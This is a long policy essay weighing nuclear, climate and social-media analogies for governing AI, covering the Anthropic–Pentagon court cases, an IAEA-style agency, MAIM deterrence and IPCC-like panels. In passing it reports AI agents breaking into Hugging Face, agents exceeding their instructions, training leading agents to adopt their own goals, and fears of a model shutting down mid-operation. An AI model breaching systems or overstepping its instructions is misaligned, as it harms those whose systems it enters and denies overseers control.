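The courts have split. In August Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its views, and she struck down one designation and President Trump's government-wide ban on Claude. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) stresses that her ruling still lets the military choose another supplier. In September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a different law. The majority took seriously Hegseth's fear that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting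 of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed similar rulings three times since 2018.

Scientists on the Manhattan Project had no comparable way to refuse. In July 1945 Szilárd and 69 colleagues signed a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first offering terms of surrender, but it never reached President Truman. Anthropic could set conditions on the use of Claude and defend them in court because it owned the model, whereas the scientists did not own the bomb they had made. But Anthropic's refusal did not stop the military from getting a frontier model, because a rival was ready to supply one. A company's limits restrict a government only if its competitors keep similar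 limits or have nothing as good to sell.

The government also argued in Lin's court that AI models are too large and opaque for the military to evaluate as it would hardware. If that is right, it applies to OpenAI's models too, so dropping one supplier doesn't solve the problem.

### Commercial pressure and state secrecy

Companies that need revenue have a reason to release models early. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the two companies' internal debates. Employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profit over safety. Worried employees are more likely than others to talk to a reporter, so her reporting doesn't show how common this fear is. Both companies are holding back models far more powerful than those they sell, which is some evidence that they can resist the pressure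 to release early. OpenAI says it has adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

The same commercial motive leads companies to release models that outsiders can examine. Anybody can pay for a public model, look for faults and publish them. They can't do this with an internal model unless the company invites them, as Anthropic did with METR, and even then the company may redact what they find. According to Mills, staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. This would keep the models away from criminals, but the public would know much less about the most capable systems. It also wouldn't remove the danger. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and the models that broke into Hugging Face included unreleased ones.

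A state programme would not need to please investors, but it might not be safer, because it could continue after the original reason for it had gone. The Manhattan Project's original purpose was to build a bomb before Germany did. By the end of 1944 it was clear that Germany was nowhere near one, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, but almost everybody else stayed.

Secrecy also hid the project from people who should have supervised it. Truman was vice president for nearly three months but learned what the project was for only after he succeeded Roosevelt in April 1945. In December 1949 the Hanford plant deliberately released thousands of curies of radioactive iodine in a secret experiment. People living downwind found out in 1986. A private owner might have hidden the release too, but it would have had more trouble citing national security as the reason.

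A government that alone controlled the most capable models could also use them against its own citizens. Mass surveillance is one of the uses Anthropic refused, and the public learned of the dispute because Anthropic was a separate organisation that could sue. But a company that kept the best models for itself would hold great power without being elected.

Vermeer finds that public-private partnerships were repeatedly used to govern nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. One such partnership for AI would give independent inspectors a legal right to examine internal models, whether a company or a government owned them. The 1946 act did something similar for atomic secrets by requiring the new commission to keep a joint committee of Congress "fully and currently informed". The committee received this information, and over the next thirty years it became one of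 the nuclear industry's strongest supporters.

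## The nuclear comparison

According to Gibbons (2026) in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, nuclear weapons have become the dominant analogy in debates about AI. People who make the comparison may mean that AI could do as much harm, that countries are racing to get it first, that governments can control the inputs needed to build it, or that an international agency could police it. Each claim depends on different conditions, so it helps to test the four separately.

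In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories were comparing how much the dangers matter, and didn't claim that AI would kill people the way a bomb does. Others have made that claim, which *Today's AI Threat*, a paper from Stanford University's security centre CISAC, calls misleadingly simple. The paper instead compares the threat to nuclear winter, the global cooling that might follow if smoke from burning cities blocked the sun. The effects of a nuclear weapon on a city are also well known, while experts still disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe at all.

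The claim about rivalry appears in a 2024 report by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The report's top recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". The precedent looks less attractive when the years after 1945 are included. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* recalls that President Kennedy put the chance of the Cuban Missile Crisis ending in nuclear war at "1 in 3 to even". OpenAI suggests the early Cold War may be the closest analogue to AI's effect on security, because several powerful technologies arrived together.

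Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared selling Nvidia's AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The technology writer Siegler thinks such talk has gone too far. The Barron's article *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Compares AI Risks to Nuclear Weapons, Proposes Safeguards* also quotes Amodei's prediction that powerful models may soon look "more like weaponizable nuclear materials" than like cars. The two comparisons don't fit together well, since he likens chips, an ingredient of AI, to finished weapons, but likens finished models to the materials for making weapons.

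Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, rejects the comparison. He has also called American export controls a failure because they pushed Chinese firms to develop their own chips. Both men have money at stake, Huang in selling chips and Amodei in staying ahead of Chinese developers. Huang is right that chips are not weapons, but that doesn't settle whether governments should control them. Machines for enriching uranium aren't weapons either, and governments restrict their sale.

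The claim about institutions also dates from May 2023, when three of OpenAI's leaders, including its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence. It would inspect AI projects above a certain level of capability or compute, require audits, and restrict how developers deployed their models. This proposal conflicts with the commission's, although both draw on nuclear history. The Manhattan Project was an attempt to get a dangerous technology first, while governments founded the IAEA partly to stop others from getting it.

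### What researchers use the analogy for

Hatz looked for academic work on the comparison by searching two databases of scholarly publications, a server for unpublished papers and the web. The search paired "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation". Hatz kept 43 works that studied some nuclear case or theory in order to give advice about AI, and sorted them by the problem they address:

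- how people first tried to control a new technology, as in the secrecy over fission research
- international security and strategy, including races and deterrence
- international institutions and agreements, above all the IAEA
- safety rules within one country, often taken from nuclear power

Hatz's main finding is that researchers often compare AI to nuclear technology for reasons other than copying nuclear policy. They also borrow concepts, learn what to avoid, and use bold proposals from the 1940s to argue that equally bold ones deserve a hearing today. Critics of the analogy usually object that AI is too different for anyone to copy nuclear policy. Hatz thinks the other uses also need some likeness between the two technologies, but less than copying a policy would.

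Concepts from the study of nuclear weapons can be useful for thinking about AI. Stafford and colleagues, for instance, combined ideas from nuclear arms races with ideas from patent races. In their 2022 model, investment in safety can make the world more dangerous, because it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner. That possibility is worth checking even if AI does not resemble a bomb.

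A warning drawn from nuclear history requires as much similarity to AI as any other lesson. The failure of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 scheme for international control of atomic energy, is a warning about AI only if whatever caused it is present again. Hatz also counts it as a lesson when researchers find that a successful nuclear policy would not suit AI. But they learn this by studying AI, and someone who had never heard of the policy could have listed the same obstacles.

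Bold proposals require the least similarity between nuclear technology and AI, because researchers cite them only to show that an idea deserves discussion, not that it would succeed. So Hatz's finding answers critics who think the analogy is worthless, but not those who say that a particular policy won't transfer. Hatz also left out works that made no recommendations about AI, so a scholar who studied nuclear history and concluded that it had nothing to teach could easily be missing from the 43. The review is therefore better evidence of how people use the analogy than of whether it helps.

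### An atomic agency for AI

The IAEA began work in 1957. A country that accepts its inspections declares its nuclear material, and inspectors measure it, seal containers, install cameras and compare what they find with the country's records. If material is missing, the agency can report the country to the United Nations Security Council, but it cannot punish anyone itself.

| Condition that helped | Atomic energy | AI |
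|---|---|---|
| Inspectors can count what matters | Yes, they watch for amounts that could make a bomb, such as 8 kg of plutonium | They could count chips, but no agreed amount of compute makes a model dangerous |
| Governments control the dangerous work | Yes, in every weapons programme | Companies own most of the chips and models |
| Members get something in return | Help with reactors, medicine and farming | Possibly access to chips and models, though open-weight models are already free |
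| The leading powers want an agency | Washington and Moscow both came to fear more nuclear-armed countries | Washington and Beijing both want to lead |
| People agree on the danger | Largely, after Hiroshima | No |

The last row exaggerates the difference. *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, by Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, rejects the story that the shock of Hiroshima convinced world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Several people in the early debates thought the spread could not be prevented. The paper also disputes a common argument against the analogy, that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses while AI has none. Most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where that line lay, and governments had to negotiate it.

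The fourth row matters more. CIRSD, a think tank, credits American dominance for decades of fairly effective nuclear governance, noting that the United States produced almost half of the world's output just after the Second World War. But the Baruch Plan failed in 1946, when that dominance was near its peak, and the agency was founded eleven years later, when the Soviet Union had its own hydrogen bombs. Boudreaux and colleagues, one of the works in Hatz's review, argue that the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers could destroy each other and saw a common interest in keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. This explanation fits the dates better, and if it's right, an AI agency would have to wait until the United States and China fear the spread of powerful models more than they fear each other.

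The IAEA is also an imperfect model for the superintelligence agency OpenAI proposes, because it mainly inspects countries without nuclear weapons and doesn't inspect the arsenals of those that have them. The new agency would need to start with the most advanced developers, who are the equivalent of the nuclear-armed countries.

Treaties between the nuclear powers are therefore a better precedent for inspecting the leaders. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles. American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years. They X-rayed some of the containers that left, because part of a permitted missile looked very similar to part of a banned one. Hickey (2024), also in Hatz's review, concludes from this that inspectors must be able to tell permitted AI systems from restricted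 ones. That would be very hard because the same chips can train a translation program or a hacking agent, and X-raying them wouldn't reveal which.

Mauricio Baker (2023) is more hopeful and thinks checking an AI treaty could become about as manageable as checking nuclear ones if inspectors focus on hardware and governments develop the methods in advance. That may work for a limit on the size of training runs. It would not work well for a rule about what a model can do, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a given ability requires.

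Some proposals copy the nuclear bargain rather than the agency. Under Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", member countries would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI widely and restrict chip supplies to countries that stayed out. This offer seems valuable only while members have something outsiders can't get elsewhere. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), the nuclear policy specialist Ankit Panda says such a bargain would be very difficult to find for AI, because it would have to satisfy the countries that lead, those close behind and those with nothing.

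### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang apply the logic of nuclear deterrence to AI. They expect that a country that built superintelligence alone could either dominate its rivals or lose control of the system, either of which would endanger everyone else. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project by hacking it or, as a last resort, bombing its data centres. In their account, every government knows this, so none dares to build superintelligence alone. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

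The name comes from mutual assured destruction. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) explains that this doctrine applies when each side's nuclear weapons can survive the other's first strike. Neither side attacks, because devastating retaliation would almost certainly follow. The paper adds that a large lead in AI could end this security by helping one side disarm the other, which would give the trailing side a strong reason to sabotage the leader.

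But MAIM threatens a much smaller loss than nuclear retaliation does, so it has to be much more reliable. Suppose a government would gain G from a decisive AI lead and lose C if a rival sabotaged the attempt, and the chance of successful sabotage is s. The attempt is worth making if:

(1 − s) × G > s × C

If the lead is worth 100 and sabotage would do 20 in damage, sabotage deters the government only when its chance of success is above 100/120, or 83%. Nuclear retaliation would do vastly more damage, perhaps 10,000 on the same scale. The threshold then falls to 100/10,100, so a 1% chance of retaliation is enough. The figures are invented, but any plausible ones would show a large gap. Sabotage might also start a war, which would increase the harm to the government that was racing ahead. But the saboteur would also fear that war, which would give it a reason to hold back.

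To sabotage a project in time, rivals would also have to know about it. When the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, American aircraft collected radioactive particles from the explosion. According to Panda's essay, analysts still disagreed about what had caused the particles, and well after 1949 President Truman seems to have doubted that the Soviets had the bomb. A breakthrough in AI would leave no such particles, and the first people to see it might keep it secret. METR needed weeks to estimate how fast Anthropic's models were improving, even with the company's cooperation.

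Supporters can reply that big data centres are visible from space and that spies can recruit staff or read their messages. These methods could help a rival find a project, but the rival would also have to know how close the project was to success.

Even a well-informed rival would need to decide when to act. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on one class of research tasks between March and October 2026, but the company didn't cross an obvious line on any single day. A developer that moves in small steps may never give its rivals a moment that seems to justify an attack. Supporters may answer that deterrence can work with vague limits. The United States has long avoided saying whether it would fight for Taiwan, and China has not invaded. But nobody can show that the vagueness is the reason, and an invasion would be easier to recognise than a gradual advance in AI.

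The most serious objection is the danger of escalation, because bombing a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would mean attacking a nuclear-armed country. Hendrycks and colleagues would reduce the danger by making clear in advance the steps from spying to open attack and by building data centres far from cities. Supporters can also point to Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that was probably the work of the United States and Israel. It wrecked about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges, and no war followed. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, and it soon replaced the centrifuges.

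Stuxnet is a better precedent for MAIM than mutual assured destruction is, because Stuxnet and MAIM both involve stopping a rival's programme before it succeeds. The record is discouraging. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq put far more people and money into a secret programme. In the early 1960s, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites but decided against it, and China tested a bomb in 1964. These cases suggest that sabotage can delay a determined government, and that powerful countries are reluctant to try it on each other. A country might be less reluctant if it expected a rival's superintelligence to end its independence, but no past case shows whether this is true.

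### The criticism of 2026

Gibbons argues that writers have paid too little attention to three parts of the comparison: command and control, safety, and the idea of a Manhattan Project. She finds a useful similarity in command. An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone's agreement, and the heads of a few AI companies make decisions about releasing models that could eventually harm millions of people. Many Americans are uneasy about the president's power, and some members of Congress have proposed limiting it.

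The usual defence of letting one person order a nuclear launch is speed, since enemy missiles could arrive in about half an hour. Releasing an AI model has no such deadline. The nuclear example is therefore a stronger argument for requiring a second approval before an AI release than before a nuclear launch.

Gibbons also notes that a president who orders a launch causes the harm directly, while a company's model does harm later, when someone misuses it. She quotes a *Foreign Affairs* essay on the analogy's problems, which finds "no comparable analog to the public release" of a powerful capability that anyone can use and improve. That is true of bombs but less so of nuclear technology in general. Canada supplied India with a research reactor for peaceful use, which India used to make the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test. But that was a deal between two governments over one reactor, whereas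 a company that publishes model weights gives them to everyone at once.

Panda's lesson about safety doesn't depend on how the technologies work. He attributes the most dangerous moments of the nuclear age, including the Cuban Missile Crisis, to misperception, poor communication and badly run organisations more than to the bomb itself. Similarly, a well-behaved AI model could contribute to a disaster if the army using it was in a hurry and had skipped the tests. The parts of nuclear safety that depend on locks and guarded storage offer far fewer lessons for AI, because a bomb can sit unused for its whole life, whereas companies build AI models for people to use all day.

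The National Interest (2025) argues that Wright and others have misread the Manhattan Project. It attributes the bomb more to decades of publicly funded science and openness among allies, especially Britain, than to three years of wartime effort. Imitating the project, on this account, would mean funding universities and welcoming foreign researchers, which is nearly the opposite of a secret crash programme. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* sees a similarity in the huge amount of construction, but notes that AI developers are mostly refining methods they already know.

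A crash programme also needs a goal that people can recognise when they reach it. The Manhattan Project had one, and reached it on 16 July 1945 when it tested an atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert. Experts disagree about what would count as artificial general intelligence, so Congress could pay for a similar project to build it without knowing when the project had finished.

*The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) argues that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. Starting at home has a practical advantage, because a government that can't inspect its own companies has little to offer foreign inspectors. The risk is that each government waits for the others, fearing that its own strict rules would help its rivals. Officials could reduce that risk by starting with measures that are useful whatever other countries do,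 such as securing model weights against theft.

### Common mistakes

Supporters of a Manhattan Project for AI often assume their country is in a race. *Are you really in a race?* recommends checking first, and offers Szilárd and the military analyst Daniel Ellsberg as cautionary examples. Szilárd helped start the American bomb programme because he feared a German bomb, but the German programme never came close to building one. Ellsberg worked on nuclear war plans when many Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. In September 1961 American intelligence cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, and Ellsberg later put the true number at four.

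The best Chinese open-weight model is only months behind the leading models, so commercial competition is real. This doesn't show that the Chinese government has a crash programme to build superintelligence, or that a lead of a few months would be decisive.

Nuclear arms control was slow and technically messy. In early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests, the Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil and the Soviets would accept three (Daley, *Proving the Negative*, 2026). They never agreed on a number. That summer they banned tests everywhere except underground, where inspections would have mattered most, and both went on testing there for almost three decades. Inspections also missed a great deal. Before 1991 the IAEA regularly visited Iraq's declared sites while Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium, partly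 at one of those sites. Röhrlich finds that governments generally adopted the measures they could agree on, even when more reliable ones were available. An AI treaty with gaps would therefore be typical of arms control, and critics who reject one for being imperfect are holding it to a standard that nuclear treaties never met.

Critics of the analogy sometimes wrongly dismiss every nuclear lesson because of one difference. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* points out that AI has no ingredient as easy to restrict as plutonium or enriched uranium. This is a strong objection to any plan that relies on controlling materials, but it does not apply to the American programme that vets everyone who works with nuclear weapons for reliability. That programme is needed because a single careless or disloyal person can do enormous damage. The same is true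 of an AI company employee who can copy the model weights.

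## The climate and social-media comparisons

People who want international control of AI also draw comparisons with climate change. In October 2023 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told the *Guardian* that the world had taken too long to respond to climate change and couldn't afford the same delay with AI. In an article that month, *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (2023), DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman and Eric Schmidt proposed copying the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science.

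The argument for a climate-style response has four premises:

1. AI could harm the whole world.
2. Those who cause the harm will leave others to bear most of the cost.
3. The industry that profits will resist restraint.
4. Governments agree on restraint more easily once they share a scientific picture of the danger.

The conclusion is that the world needs a scientific panel for AI, followed by treaties. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) relies on the fourth premise, arguing from climate change that a shared understanding is "an important first step toward collective action".

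The second premise explains why climate change needs treaties. Suppose it costs a country $50 to avoid emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide, and that tonne would do $200 of damage worldwide. If 2% of that damage would fall on the country itself, it would be paying $50 to save $4, so it does better by leaving the work to others. Some AI risks are different because they fall first on the country where they originate. If an American company's agent shuts down American hospitals, the American government has a reason to act without a treaty. The climate argument fits a disease designed with AI much better, because the disease would cross borders.

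The third premise is half true of AI, because AI companies have resisted particular rules more than the idea that there is a danger. Exxon's own scientists forecast global warming accurately from the late 1970s, while the company cast doubt on it in public. But the heads of the leading AI companies signed the 2023 statement about the risk of extinction from AI. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

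### Measuring the danger

Climate negotiators have a number to negotiate about. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, and warming rises roughly in line with the total that people have emitted:

warming ≈ 0.45°C × (tonnes emitted ÷ 1,000 billion)

The IPCC puts the likely range of warming from each trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide at 0.27 to 0.63°C. The world emits about 40 billion tonnes a year, which adds about 0.02°C, so officials can convert a national pledge into a share of a temperature limit. Scientists have also measured carbon dioxide in the air at the same Hawaiian observatory since 1958.

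Nobody knows how much risk a given amount of AI adds, and compute is a poor measure of it because algorithms keep improving. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found no consensus on how best to model AI risk. The European Union's code of practice asks companies to use "state of the art" methods but doesn't define them. Jackson and colleagues point out that nuclear engineers can specify most of the ways a reactor might fail, whereas a general-purpose model works in open-ended conditions and can hide its own errors.

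AI researchers also disagree far more than climate scientists do. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similar disaster was 5%, but between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, put it at 10% or more. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that role for a leading AI research conference, but admits that most AI researchers have never worked on building a consensus.

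This disagreement is not a good reason to do without a panel. The IPCC's first report, in 1990, said that the warming observed so far might be largely natural and that scientists would probably need another decade or more to be sure. Climate scientists started with more common ground, though, because physicists had known since the nineteenth century that carbon dioxide traps heat. An AI panel has to start with less agreement, on a subject that changes every few months.

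### How the IPCC works

Hundreds of scientists volunteer to review published studies for the IPCC, which does no research of its own. The studies cover the physical climate, the effects of warming and ways to limit it. Other experts and governments then comment on the drafts. Finally, officials from the IPCC's 195 member governments can go through the Summary for Policymakers line by line with the authors until they agree. According to the IPCC (2024), the authors take part to keep any changes consistent with the full report, which governments accept without discussing every line.

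This procedure makes it harder for a government to disown the findings later. De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* describes how it gives member states a sense of ownership. It also lets them remove text they dislike. In 2023 Finland wanted the summary to call fossil fuels the root cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia objected and the line didn't appear, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*.

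The IPCC is also slow, and each completed cycle has taken longer than the one before, according to the dates in Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the current dispute.

| Cycle | Began | Final report | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | November 1988 | August 1990 | 1 year 9 months |
| Second | February 1992 | December 1995 | 3 years 10 months |
| Third | September 1997 | September 2001 | 4 years |
| Fourth | April 2002 | November 2007 | 5 years 7 months |
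| Fifth | April 2008 | November 2014 | 6 years 7 months |
| Sixth | October 2015 | March 2023 | 7 years 5 months |
| Seventh | July 2023 | 2029 (planned) | About 6 years |

The pandemic accounts for part of the sixth cycle's length. An AI panel on the same schedule would have started work in the month AlphaGo, a program that played only Go, first beat a professional player, and reported in the month OpenAI released GPT-4, when chatbots were passing bar exams.

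Governments have now failed at six meetings in a row to agree on dates for the reports of the IPCC's seventh cycle. Many want the three main reports in time for a 2028 review of progress under the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among those that want some of them later, arguing that developing countries need more time to contribute. De Pryck told Carbon Brief that "clearly, there is obstruction", though she also thought some of the complaints were legitimate. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 governments agreed a budget for 2027, which kept the work going, but put off the timetable until March. Despite the dispute, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a paper from November, calls the IPCC a blueprint for AI.

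### The AI panels of 2026

Two bodies already do something like the IPCC's job for AI, and neither lets governments edit its conclusions line by line.

| | IPCC | *International AI Safety Report* | UN scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report | 1990 | January 2025 | July 2026 (preliminary) |
| Time between main reports | 6 to 7 years recently | About a year | A year |
| Role of governments | Approve the summary line by line | Over 30 countries and organisations nominate advisers, who comment on drafts | Set up the panel, but don't approve its text |
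| Recommends policies? | No, but it assesses options | No | No |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, and its writers have full control of the content. The United Nations General Assembly set up its own panel of 40 experts, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its *Preliminary Report* appeared less than four months after the panel first met.

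The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can also publish short briefs between annual reports. It released its first, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, on 21 September 2026, about two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The brief blames neglected security practices, but also warns that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. The IPCC could not have responded nearly as quickly. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that such briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

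Even a yearly report may be too slow. Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) reports the panel's finding that the complexity of tasks AI can do doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of 3.3 to 8 between reports.

The faster process has meant that governments promise less. The United States supported the first *International AI Safety Report* but declined to back the second. Under IPCC rules, it would have had to argue its objections in person. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, developing countries in the negotiations over the UN panel wanted a way for governments to give guidance, but richer countries refused.

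Independence from companies is harder to secure. Four of the UN panel's 40 experts work mainly for big American technology firms. Climate scientists can measure the air without an oil company's permission, but the companies that build frontier models hold much of the evidence about them. Yoshua Bengio both chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than it looks.

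Some critics reject the model altogether. In *Ex Google CEO’s Call for UN Organization Focused on Artificial Intelligence*, James Broughel of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, cites criticism of the IPCC's reports and calls Schmidt's proposal a "historic mistake". *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) draws a more useful lesson from the same history. It argues that panels should assess evidence and leave regulation to others, but report faster than the older bodies do. That seems right for AI, though such a panel can only inform a treaty, and governments would still have to want one.

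### "Deniers" and doomed treaties

The climate comparison also encourages people to treat doubters as deniers. In a 2023 essay for *Time*, the physicist Max Tegmark complained that people were responding to superintelligence with denial, mockery and resignation. He compared this response to *Don't Look Up*, a film whose makers intended its story of an ignored comet as a satire on climate politics.

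"Denier" is a fair word for someone who rejects a result that many independent measurements support. No such result exists for the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, so calling the skeptical superforecasters deniers assumes the answer to the question they and their opponents were debating. The word would fit someone who now insists that AI agents never exceed their instructions, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both published records of agents doing so.

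Pessimists misuse climate history in a different way. They point out that global emissions from fossil fuels are about two-thirds higher than in 1990, despite decades of reports and summits, and conclude that countries can't cooperate on AI either.

Climate cooperation has had some success. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century, down from the 3–3.5°C projected when governments adopted the Paris Agreement. Part of that drop came from cheap solar panels and the subsidies and targets that helped make them cheap. The 1987 treaty on the ozone layer did much better, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out.

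Climate change and AI also differ greatly in how many people are involved. Billions of people have to change how they heat homes, travel and farm to stop warming, but only a few companies, mostly in the United States and China, train frontier models. Climate history doesn't show whether AI would be easier or harder to restrain than carbon. It might be easier because a deal between two governments could cover most of those companies, or harder because of what a country risks by acting alone. A country that cuts emissions alone mainly loses money, whereas one that slows AI alone may fear losing a war.

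### Did social media cause harm?

Senator Richard Blumenthal told a hearing on AI in May 2023 that "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media," and he wanted it to act on AI before the threats became real. That year Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who campaign against manipulative technology, called social media humanity's "first contact" with AI and said humanity had lost.

The argument that social media shows why AI should be regulated early depends on three separate claims: that social media caused serious harm, that earlier rules would have prevented it, and that AI is similar in the ways that matter. People often treat evidence for the first claim, which is itself disputed, as if it proved all three.

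| Study | Design | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Allcott and colleagues (2020) | About 1,660 American Facebook users, some randomly chosen and paid to leave for four weeks in 2018 | Well-being up 0.09 standard deviations, political polarisation on issues down 0.16, news knowledge down 0.19 |
| Guess and colleagues (2023) | About 23,000 Facebook and 21,000 Instagram users, some given posts in time order for three months around the 2020 election | Less time on the platforms, no significant change in polarisation |
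| Nyhan and colleagues (2023) | About 23,000 Facebook users, some shown a third fewer posts from like-minded sources | No measurable change in political attitudes |
| Allcott and colleagues (2025) | About 20,000 Facebook and 16,000 Instagram users, some paid to leave for six weeks before the 2020 election | Emotional state up 0.06 (Facebook) and 0.04 (Instagram) standard deviations |
| Braghieri and colleagues (2022) | Comparison of American colleges as Facebook reached them between 2004 and 2006 | Students' mental health worse by 0.085 standard deviations |

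These effects are small for the average person. An improvement of 0.09 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. But a small average effect can include large effects on a small share of users, and billions of people use these products.

The evidence on politics is weaker than many people assume. The three studies of the 2020 election tested changes lasting a few weeks or months on adults who had used the platforms for years, so they can't show what a decade of Facebook did to American politics. Meta also worked with the researchers, and its emergency measures against misinformation around the election may have made its ordinary feed less harmful than usual.

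The dispute about social media's effect on teenagers is fiercer. The share of American adolescents reporting a major depressive episode in the past year roughly doubled between 2009 and 2019, and the psychologist Jonathan Haidt blames smartphones and social media. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of 355,358 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. Haidt and his colleagues replied that this analysis combined television with social media, and that the link with well-being was stronger for girls who used social media heavily.

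Neither the rise in depression nor the surveys can establish the cause, since unhappy teenagers may spend more time online. The college study avoids this problem because Facebook's arrival on a campus didn't depend on how any one student felt. But its subjects were older than the teenagers in the dispute and used a much simpler version of Facebook.

Experiments that pay individuals to quit may also miss the harm Haidt has in mind. A girl who quits Instagram by herself can lose touch with friends who stay, but she might benefit if they all quit together. Australia has barred under-16s from the main platforms since December 2025. If enough of them stop using the platforms, we could learn more about the effects of quitting together by comparing Australia with similar countries than by running another survey.

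Courts have been more decisive than researchers. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a child who had become a heavy user, a day after a verdict in New Mexico (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). The award was $6 million (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). A judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, and Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). In August, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and strengthen child safety to settle claims by 47 states (PBS News, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026).

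The Los Angeles jury had to decide whether the companies' designs had more likely than not harmed one young woman. The designs could have harmed her even if their average effect across all teenagers is small. The settlement shows how much Meta would pay to end the states' case, but it isn't a finding about what caused the rise in depression.

### Would earlier rules have helped?

Governments did act early. In 1998, Congress passed a children's privacy law that required websites to get parents' consent before collecting data from children under 13. Facebook and others responded by banning under-13s, many of whom entered a false date of birth. In January 2008, 49 state attorneys general, worried mainly about sexual predators, reached a child-safety agreement with MySpace, then the leading social network. Facebook hadn't yet introduced the "like" button, and few people were worried about feeds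 making teenagers depressed.

These examples suggest that officials who act early will aim at the danger they can already see, and may write a rule that companies can satisfy by adding a box to tick. They don't show that early rules are useless. Better age checks or a ban on certain features might have helped, but officials would have had to know which features to ban.

The most important early law protected the companies. In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable for a user's defamatory post because it moderated its message boards. Congress feared that websites would stop moderating, so the following year it passed Section 230, which protects sites from liability for users' posts even if they remove some in good faith. The law let small sites host millions of strangers' comments, but it also blocked many lawsuits over harm. The plaintiffs in the Los Angeles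 case avoided this obstacle by suing over the design of the products instead of the posts.

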